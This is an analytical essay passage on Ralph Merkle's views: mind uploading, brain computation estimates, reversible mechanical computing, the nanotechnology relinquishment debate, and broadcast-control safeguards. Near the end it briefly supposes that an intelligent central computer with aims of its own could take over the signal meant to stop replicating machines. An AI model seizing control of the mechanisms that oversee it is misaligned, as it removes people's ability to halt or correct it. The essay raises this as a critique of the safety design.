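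Even a perfect model might be a different person from the patient. If the scan left the original brain unharmed, the patient would get up from the table, and the uploaded mind would sincerely claim to be him. Most people would say that the patient had survived and the computer held a copy. It is hard to see why destroying his brain during the scan should turn the copy into him.

Merkle's answer is to try it and see. He imagines asking an upload whether it is a different person, and it replies, "Nope, I'm me." If outsiders can't tell the difference either, and the errors in the model are smaller than the effects of a beer or a night's sleep, he thinks the grounds for objection are "getting rather slim". This is a good reply to the worry that the model would be inaccurate, but it doesn't help show that the upload is the same person, because an accurate copy would give the same answer whether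 or not the original person had survived.

Merkle could reply that a person is just a pattern of memory and personality, so anything with that pattern is that person, but this is a philosophical premise that no interview with an upload could test. His notes on information-theoretic death quote the roboticist Hans Moravec expressing this view, and the definition itself suggests it, since it depends only on whether memory and personality are recoverable.

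The disagreement affects which preservation method a patient might choose. The tools that Merkle described at Alcor's 2006 conference would repair tissue in place, so a patient who rejects uploading could still accept cryonics. Aldehyde fixation suits people who accept uploading. In the Brain Preservation Foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain*, the foundation's president, Kenneth Hayworth, calls the method "cryonics for uploaders". At Vitalist Bay, Merkle's interviewer asked whether the pattern is enough or survival requires "continuity of consciousness". The Lifeboat Foundation's summary lists the question without his answer.

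### How much computing is a brain worth?

Merkle first estimated the brain's computing power for a newsletter, using three methods, one of which he revised in the 1993 article. *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (Merkle, 1989) describes all three. One multiplies the number of synapses by how often they fire. Another estimates the computation done by the retina and scales it up to the whole brain. The third divides the brain's usable power, about 10 watts, by the energy needed to move a nerve impulse one millimetre, which he takes as the typical distance between synapses.

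| Method | 1989, operations per second | 1993, operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Counting synapses | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ |
| Scaling up the retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
| Energy of nerve impulses | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹² |
| His overall range | 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ | 10¹² to 10¹⁶ |

The energy estimate fell more than 600-fold in four years because Merkle recalculated how much energy an impulse uses. In 1993 he thought the true figure lay near the bottom of his range, but he used the top figure to be safe.

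His 2015 keynote implicitly used the top figure again. A one-litre molecular computer would have 10¹⁸ logic elements, each switching a billion times a second, for a total of 10²⁷ operations a second. Merkle equated this with 10¹¹ people, which implies 10¹⁶ operations a second for each brain.

The units don't match, so this estimate is less cautious than it sounds. A logic operation is the smallest step a computer takes, such as combining two bits, and a single multiplication needs thousands of them. Merkle allowed for this when he said that the same litre equalled ten million of IBM's BlueGene supercomputers. That works out at 10²⁰ logic operations a second for each BlueGene, whereas one from the late 2000s performed roughly 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, so he was apparently counting about 100,000 logic operations per arithmetic operation. For brains, he counted one logic operation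 per synapse event. If a synapse event takes as much work as an arithmetic operation, his litre equals about a million people, not 100 billion. The right figure may lie in between, since a synapse is much less precise than a supercomputer.

### Three million watts or two

Merkle told the audience that with conventional logic, his one-litre computer would consume three million watts, as much as 3,000 hairdryers. That is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each of its 10²⁷ operations per second. As Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) explains, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The three million watts are therefore close to the theoretical minimum for a computer that erases a bit at every step,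 and ordinary chips would need far more.

Reversible computing avoids the minimum by not erasing information. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs one. If the output is 0, any of three inputs could have produced it, so information is lost. A Fredkin gate takes three bits and outputs three. The first controls whether the other two swap places, so the inputs can always be worked out from the outputs. However, a reversible program must store its intermediate results or run backwards to clear them, which takes extra memory and time.

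In Salt Lake City, Merkle declined to explain this, said "It'll work, don't worry", and promised it would cut the power to a couple of watts. Three years later Merkle, Freitas and four co-authors published a design with no electronics in *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints*. Stiff bars turn on pivots, and each bar's position stands for 0 or 1. In the basic part, a "lock", either of two bars can move, but moving one jams the other. Locks joined by a bar that works like a pair of scales can form every kind of logic gate, including the Fredkin gate. When the clock that drives the mechanism turns backwards, the computation runs backwards.

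The paper calculates that, at molecular size and 100 million cycles a second, friction in one joint would waste 2.4 × 10⁻²⁷ joules per cycle. A whole lock would waste about ten times as much, which is still some 100,000 times below Landauer's minimum. At the size modelled in the paper, 10¹⁸ locks would fill only about six millilitres of the litre. They would use 2.4 watts at that speed, which is what Merkle had promised, but his one-litre computer was to run ten times faster. Because friction per operation rises with speed, each lock would perform ten times as many operations and use ten times as much energy on each, for a total of about 240 watts. That is still far below three million watts, but it counts only friction in the joints. The clock would also have to recover almost all the energy it put in, and closely packed joints might interfere with one another. Nobody had built a working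 system of this kind when the paper appeared.

### Why power is not enough

When Merkle's brain estimates first circulated in 1989, Thomas Donaldson, a fellow cryonicist, asked what they meant. Merkle quotes the question in his reply, *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits* (1989). It was a good question, because the number of operations a computer can perform does not determine what it does with them. A toddler, for example, has more computing power than a professor if we measure it by counting synapses. Merkle acknowledged in his newsletter article that software "remains a major challenge", but he was confident that people would eventually write it, and that one computer would then have the abilities of a billion to a trillion human beings.

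Japan's K computer reached 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second in 2011, matching Merkle's highest estimate for a brain, but it ran the physics and weather simulations it was programmed to run. Uploading is meant to avoid the problem of writing software for a mind by copying a program that already works, but someone must first read that program out of the tissue. A laptop has more than enough computing power for the nematode's 300 neurons, yet the median neuroscientist in the 2025 survey did not expect anyone to emulate the worm until about 2045.

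## The dangers he saw and how he would handle them

The best-known warning about molecular manufacturing came from someone who shared many of Merkle's expectations. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a *Wired* article, Joy (2000) thought it quite likely that the breakthrough to molecular assemblers would come within 20 years. He also expected computers to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day by 2030. Both men had already considered the dangers. In 1989 Joy told the Foresight Institute's first nanotechnology conference that scientists couldn't do the work and ignore its ethics. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology would not succeed any time soon, and he stopped worrying for ten years. The 1992 book that printed his talk also contains a chapter, "Risk Assessment", that Merkle lists among his own publications.

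Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because each could produce things that copy themselves, so that one machine could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but with the new technologies, knowledge alone might be enough for a small group or even one person to cause a catastrophe. In the nanotechnology version of this fear, nicknamed "gray goo", tiny machines turn living matter into more of themselves faster than anyone can stop them.

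Joy's remedy was relinquishment, meaning that society would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit its pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, which was followed by treaties on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. Such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so a country that develops them also helps its enemies. Joy admitted that nanotechnology would be harder to police, because companies would be developing it for sale and inspectors would need access on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise some privacy and trade secrets.

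### The exchange at Stanford

At the Stanford symposium, soon after Joy's article appeared, Merkle argued for research to find out whether nanotechnology favours attack or defence. According to The Integrity Papers, Joy asked him, "Is nanotechnology mainly offensive or defensive?" and Merkle "fudged" his reply. Listeners' accounts differ on whether Joy was asking about nanotechnology or biological weapons. Biological weapons fairly clearly favour the attacker, since a new disease can spread long before anyone has a vaccine, but nobody knew which side nanotechnology would favour.

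Merkle did not know whether the technology would favour attack or defence. That was consistent with his case for research, which depended on the question being open, but it meant he could not be confident that developing the technology would make people safer. The same attendee paraphrases him as warning that whoever does not get there first may lose to someone with a different view of the world. That is a reason to hurry even if the technology favours attack, and Joy feared that kind of race. Kurzweil, who had mocked Joy with a fake press release, conceded before the end that developing everything at full speed was probably naive. The attendee recorded no concession from Merkle.

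### If 0.01% ignore the ban

Merkle gave *Ubiquity*, a magazine of the computing society ACM, his main argument against relinquishment in June 2000. Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM* quotes him as saying that relinquishment, "unless it is absolutely 100 percent effective, is not effective at all". He argued that if 99.99% of people obey a ban, the 0.01% who care least about warnings will still develop the technology.

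In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle argued against blocking the research because attempts to do so would fail and would mainly slow down responsible groups working on defences. Their argument also assumes that, without a ban, responsible groups would develop the technology first and that their lead would help the defender.

The first premise was common among advocates of nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents and Abuse* treats it as a truism that people will almost surely develop any fairly cheap technology with enormous commercial, medical and military uses. Somebody always breaks the rules, which makes this seem inescapable, but Merkle's 0.01% is a share of the population and shows little about what those people can do. In 2015, 0.01% of the US government's nanotechnology budget was about $150,000. At that rate, it would take more than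 6,000 years to raise the billion dollars that Merkle thought a nanofactory would cost.

A government that cheated on a ban would be far more dangerous than a few outlaws. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme. This is good evidence for Merkle's view and weakens Joy's favourite example. Yet in 2015 Merkle complained that nobody was funding a focused effort, and no outlaw group had taken up the work in the 15 years since his interview. Informal restraint, or lack of interest, had evidently delayed the technology. Better computers and chemistry will make the work cheaper, so a ban might only delay it further, but a delay would help if people used it to prepare.

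If nobody banned the work, responsible groups would plausibly lead, since they would probably have more money and talent. But their success would also help everyone behind them by proving that the machines work, training people to build them and creating designs for others to steal. This was the reasoning behind giving up biological weapons, and Merkle's percentage is not an answer to it.

Even some of Merkle's allies doubted that a lead would favour defence. Glenn Reynolds, a member of Foresight's board, wrote that in the early days of nanotechnology "dangerous technologies may enjoy an advantage", according to the Foresight Institute. He concluded that society might have too little technology rather than too much. Freitas and Merkle also quote Reynolds's example of a British law of 1875 against private experiments with explosives and rockets, after which German missiles fell on London rather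 than British missiles on Germany. This is a weak example, because British rockets would have let Britain retaliate but could not have protected London by shooting down V-2s.

Drexler had proposed an "active shield", an artificial immune system for the biosphere. Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. Freitas analysed runaway replication in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*. A commenter on the technology site Slashdot, in a discussion headed *The Dangers of Nanotech* (Krees, 2001), summarised him as concluding that gray goo would either spread very slowly or give off so much heat that satellites could detect it. Detection would provide a warning, but people would still need some way to stop the goo.

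The best reply to Merkle is that an imperfect ban can still be useful. If it leaves fewer groups working on the technology, each with less money and fewer experts, it lowers the risk and gives everyone else longer to prepare. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* argues that some restriction is probably necessary but too much would encourage covert development.

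By 2004 Merkle had accepted part of this reply. He and Freitas called for a "carefully targeted moratorium or outright legal ban" on the most dangerous manufacturing systems, with regulation for the rest. They pointed out that treaties restrict nuclear explosives to a handful of nations, and acknowledged that some countries try to cheat. By the standard Merkle set in *Ubiquity*, such a ban would be worthless. But a targeted ban makes more sense than a general one because responsible groups could still build safe systems and study defences, and it is a better position than the one he took in 2000. Joy had also changed his position, and Freitas and Merkle quote him in late 2003 as wanting to "give the good guys a head start".

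### Accidents and the broadcast architecture

Merkle distinguished accidents from deliberate abuse in IEEE Spectrum's *Nanotechnology* (2001), a short article for engineers. The accident people feared most was a replicating machine that escaped and consumed the biosphere. He thought this fear came from a false comparison with living things, the only replicators most people know. A bacterium can feed itself in a pond, but the machines he had in mind would be like factory robots, useless without electricity, instructions and ready-made parts.

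His example was "exponential assembly" at Zyvex, where he worked. One tiny robotic arm on a silicon wafer picks up prepared parts from known positions and builds more arms on a facing wafer. The number of arms can grow exponentially, but only while someone supplies parts, power and control signals. Merkle compared an arm cut off from these to an assembly-line robot dropped in the middle of a forest.

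The broadcast architecture applies the same idea to molecular machines. Most earlier designs for self-copying machines carried a complete set of plans, as living cells do. Freitas and Merkle separate the computer from the constructor, the part that does the building. A central computer, large enough for people to control directly, stores the plans and works out each step. It then sends a simple instruction to great numbers of constructors at once, for example as changes in pressure. Each constructor carries out the instruction and waits for the next. Together they can build copies of themselves, or anything else, even though none of them holds the plans, and they stop when the signal stops. Leaving the plans out also makes each constructor smaller and simpler.

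Freitas and Merkle compare this to a cell, whose nucleus sends RNA instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, the structures that build proteins. The comparison also reveals a weakness, since viruses multiply by giving ribosomes their own instructions. After the symposium, Mike Linksvayer similarly worried on a mailing list that anyone who found a security flaw could broadcast bad instructions. Billy Brown (2000) replied that there would be far fewer complex control systems to look after, and that each could have more backup. More backup would protect against breakdowns but do little to stop an intruder who has the right codes.

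Merkle and Freitas helped draft the Foresight Guidelines, which include broadcast control among several safeguards. The first version grew out of a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Freitas and Merkle reproduce the principles. The most important is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The table below lists the safeguards and adds the kind of misuse each would still allow.

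| Safeguard | How it works | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast control | The machine copies itself only while an outside signal instructs it | Someone who takes over the signal |
| Artificial fuel or "vitamin" | The machine needs an ingredient that does not exist in nature | Someone who supplies the ingredient |
| Encrypted plans | Any copying error scrambles the whole plan, so altered copies fail | Someone who redesigns the machine on purpose |
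| Termination date | The machine stops working after a set time | A builder who leaves out the timer |
| Audit trail | Records allow investigators to trace each replicator | A builder who keeps no records |

Encrypting the plans is a neat way to keep the machines from evolving. Bacteria can evolve because their offspring often survive small copying errors, but a single wrong digit in an encrypted plan would turn the entire plan into nonsense.

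Together these measures are a strong reason to think a well-designed factory would not produce gray goo by accident. Freitas and Merkle quote the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's list of what gray goo would need: mobility, a protective shell, its own plans and computers, a way to digest random chemicals, and the ability to build. The small fabricators inside a nanofactory would have only the last of these, so engineers would have to add the other four on purpose. The fabricators would also be inert outside the factory.

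A reader commenting on a post about Merkle by the science writer David Bradley agreed that broadcast control was far safer, but pointed out that it would take only one clever, disturbed person to build a replicator without it. Kurzweil's essay *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* adds that a system using Merkle's design would still replicate at some level, so a defect in the safeguard could endanger everything. Merkle did not deny the danger. In a commentary forwarded to a mailing list in *Repost from Foresight re nt hazards* (Butler, 2001), he criticised people who tried to calm the public with poor arguments that such machines were impossible, writing that "bad science is bad science". He and Freitas also conceded that manufacturing systems which can be safe "could also be made dangerous".

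### Watching for attacks

Merkle proposed countering deliberate abuse with surveillance and stronger defences. In the *Spectrum* article, he imagined networks of sensors that would quickly detect an arms build-up. Lighter and smarter materials would improve existing weapons, and replicating factories would produce defences in huge quantities. He thought vigorous research was the best preparation because it would teach people about both the threats and the countermeasures.

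The same factories could produce an attacker's weapons just as quickly. If a nanofactory could copy itself in a day, a country that started ten days before its rival would have about 1,000 times as many factories. Only people who trusted that country would find its lead reassuring. Inspectors can find a missile plant from the air, but they could not find a machine on somebody's desk that way, so effective surveillance would have to reach into private homes and companies. Joy had admitted that his inspections would take away some of people's privacy. Merkle's plan would need much the same access, but he did not mention the loss of privacy in *Spectrum*.

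### A quiet project run by responsible people

In 2015, when someone in Salt Lake City asked how to reduce the risk of destructive uses, Merkle recommended a "low profile development project that small numbers of people know about", funded by very responsible groups. He referred the questioner to the Foresight Guidelines, then added that the point was moot for the moment because no such project appeared to be under way.

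After Merkle said that a focused effort would bring the technology sooner, another listener asked whether such an effort would be "at odds with mitigating risk". He replied that it depended on publicity. A large public project that disclosed its methods to everyone would add risk, he said, but a discreet one could sell the products and keep the technology to itself. The Guidelines similarly leave most products open to everyone but restrict the means of developing them to "responsible actors".

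Merkle did not say who would decide which people are responsible. The Guidelines define responsible actors as those who have agreed to follow the Guidelines, so actors qualify largely by making a promise. Companies that certified their compliance might get cheaper insurance, and those that refused should, "if possible", lose access to technology and markets. These incentives are useful for businesses but would not deter a government that wanted weapons. In the Slashdot discussion, a commenter who also wanted the "good guys" to stay ahead admitted that this avoided the questions of who defines the good guys and whether a commanding lead would corrupt them.

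Secrecy makes both questions harder to answer. The Guidelines call for audit trails, legal liability and fair procedures for inspection, but outsiders cannot inspect a project they don't know about. A rival government that merely suspected its existence might start its own secret project. A project could still have good reason to hide particular designs, as laboratories do with dangerous pathogens, if independent inspectors could see them. In Merkle's own field, cryptographers publish their methods so that others can try to break them, and keep only the keys secret. A project could similarly publish its safety design and keep its broadcast codes secret, but he didn't suggest this in Salt Lake City.

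He also wanted publicity for practical reasons. At the end of the same session he asked the audience for the names of rich people who might contribute $20 million. The project he later joined in Ottawa was also fairly open, since the Canadian government announced its budget and the researchers published their methods.

### What he said about intelligent machines

Joy had also warned that intelligent robots, which he thought possible by 2030, might replace the human species. Merkle said far less about this than about gray goo, although he appeared alongside Kurzweil and Moravec and promised a one-litre computer with more power than all human brains. His *Spectrum* article divides the major concerns into abuse and accidents, and neither discussion includes a machine with aims of its own. In the 2015 keynote, he mentions the danger from artificial intelligence only when summarising Joy's article,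 in a mocking list of the ways "we would all die".

The blog post *SU Exec Program day 2* (2009), on Merkle's lectures at Singularity University, mentions no discussion of AI risk, though a listener taking notes can easily leave things out. Merkle came nearest to the subject in the 2004 book, where he and Freitas regretted that Congress had dropped a proposed study of safe nanotechnology. The study would have covered the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence, along with six other topics.

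The gap affects his safety proposals because the broadcast architecture works only if the central computer does what its owners want. If that computer were intelligent and had other aims, it would control the signal meant to stop the machines.

On his home page, Merkle recommends Nick Bostrom's talk "The end of humanity" in a short list of "interesting talks". Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute, where Merkle lectured in 2007. The recommendation shows that Merkle thought human extinction was worth hearing about, but it doesn't show what he believed about it.

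On the same page he argues that bitcoin-related ideas could improve government through a "DAO Democracy". A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) follows rules written into shared software instead of relying on a central manager. His 2016 essay on the subject is "DAOs, Democracy and Governance". Any fuller statement of his views on controlling intelligent machines is most likely in that essay or in his prepared remarks at Stanford.
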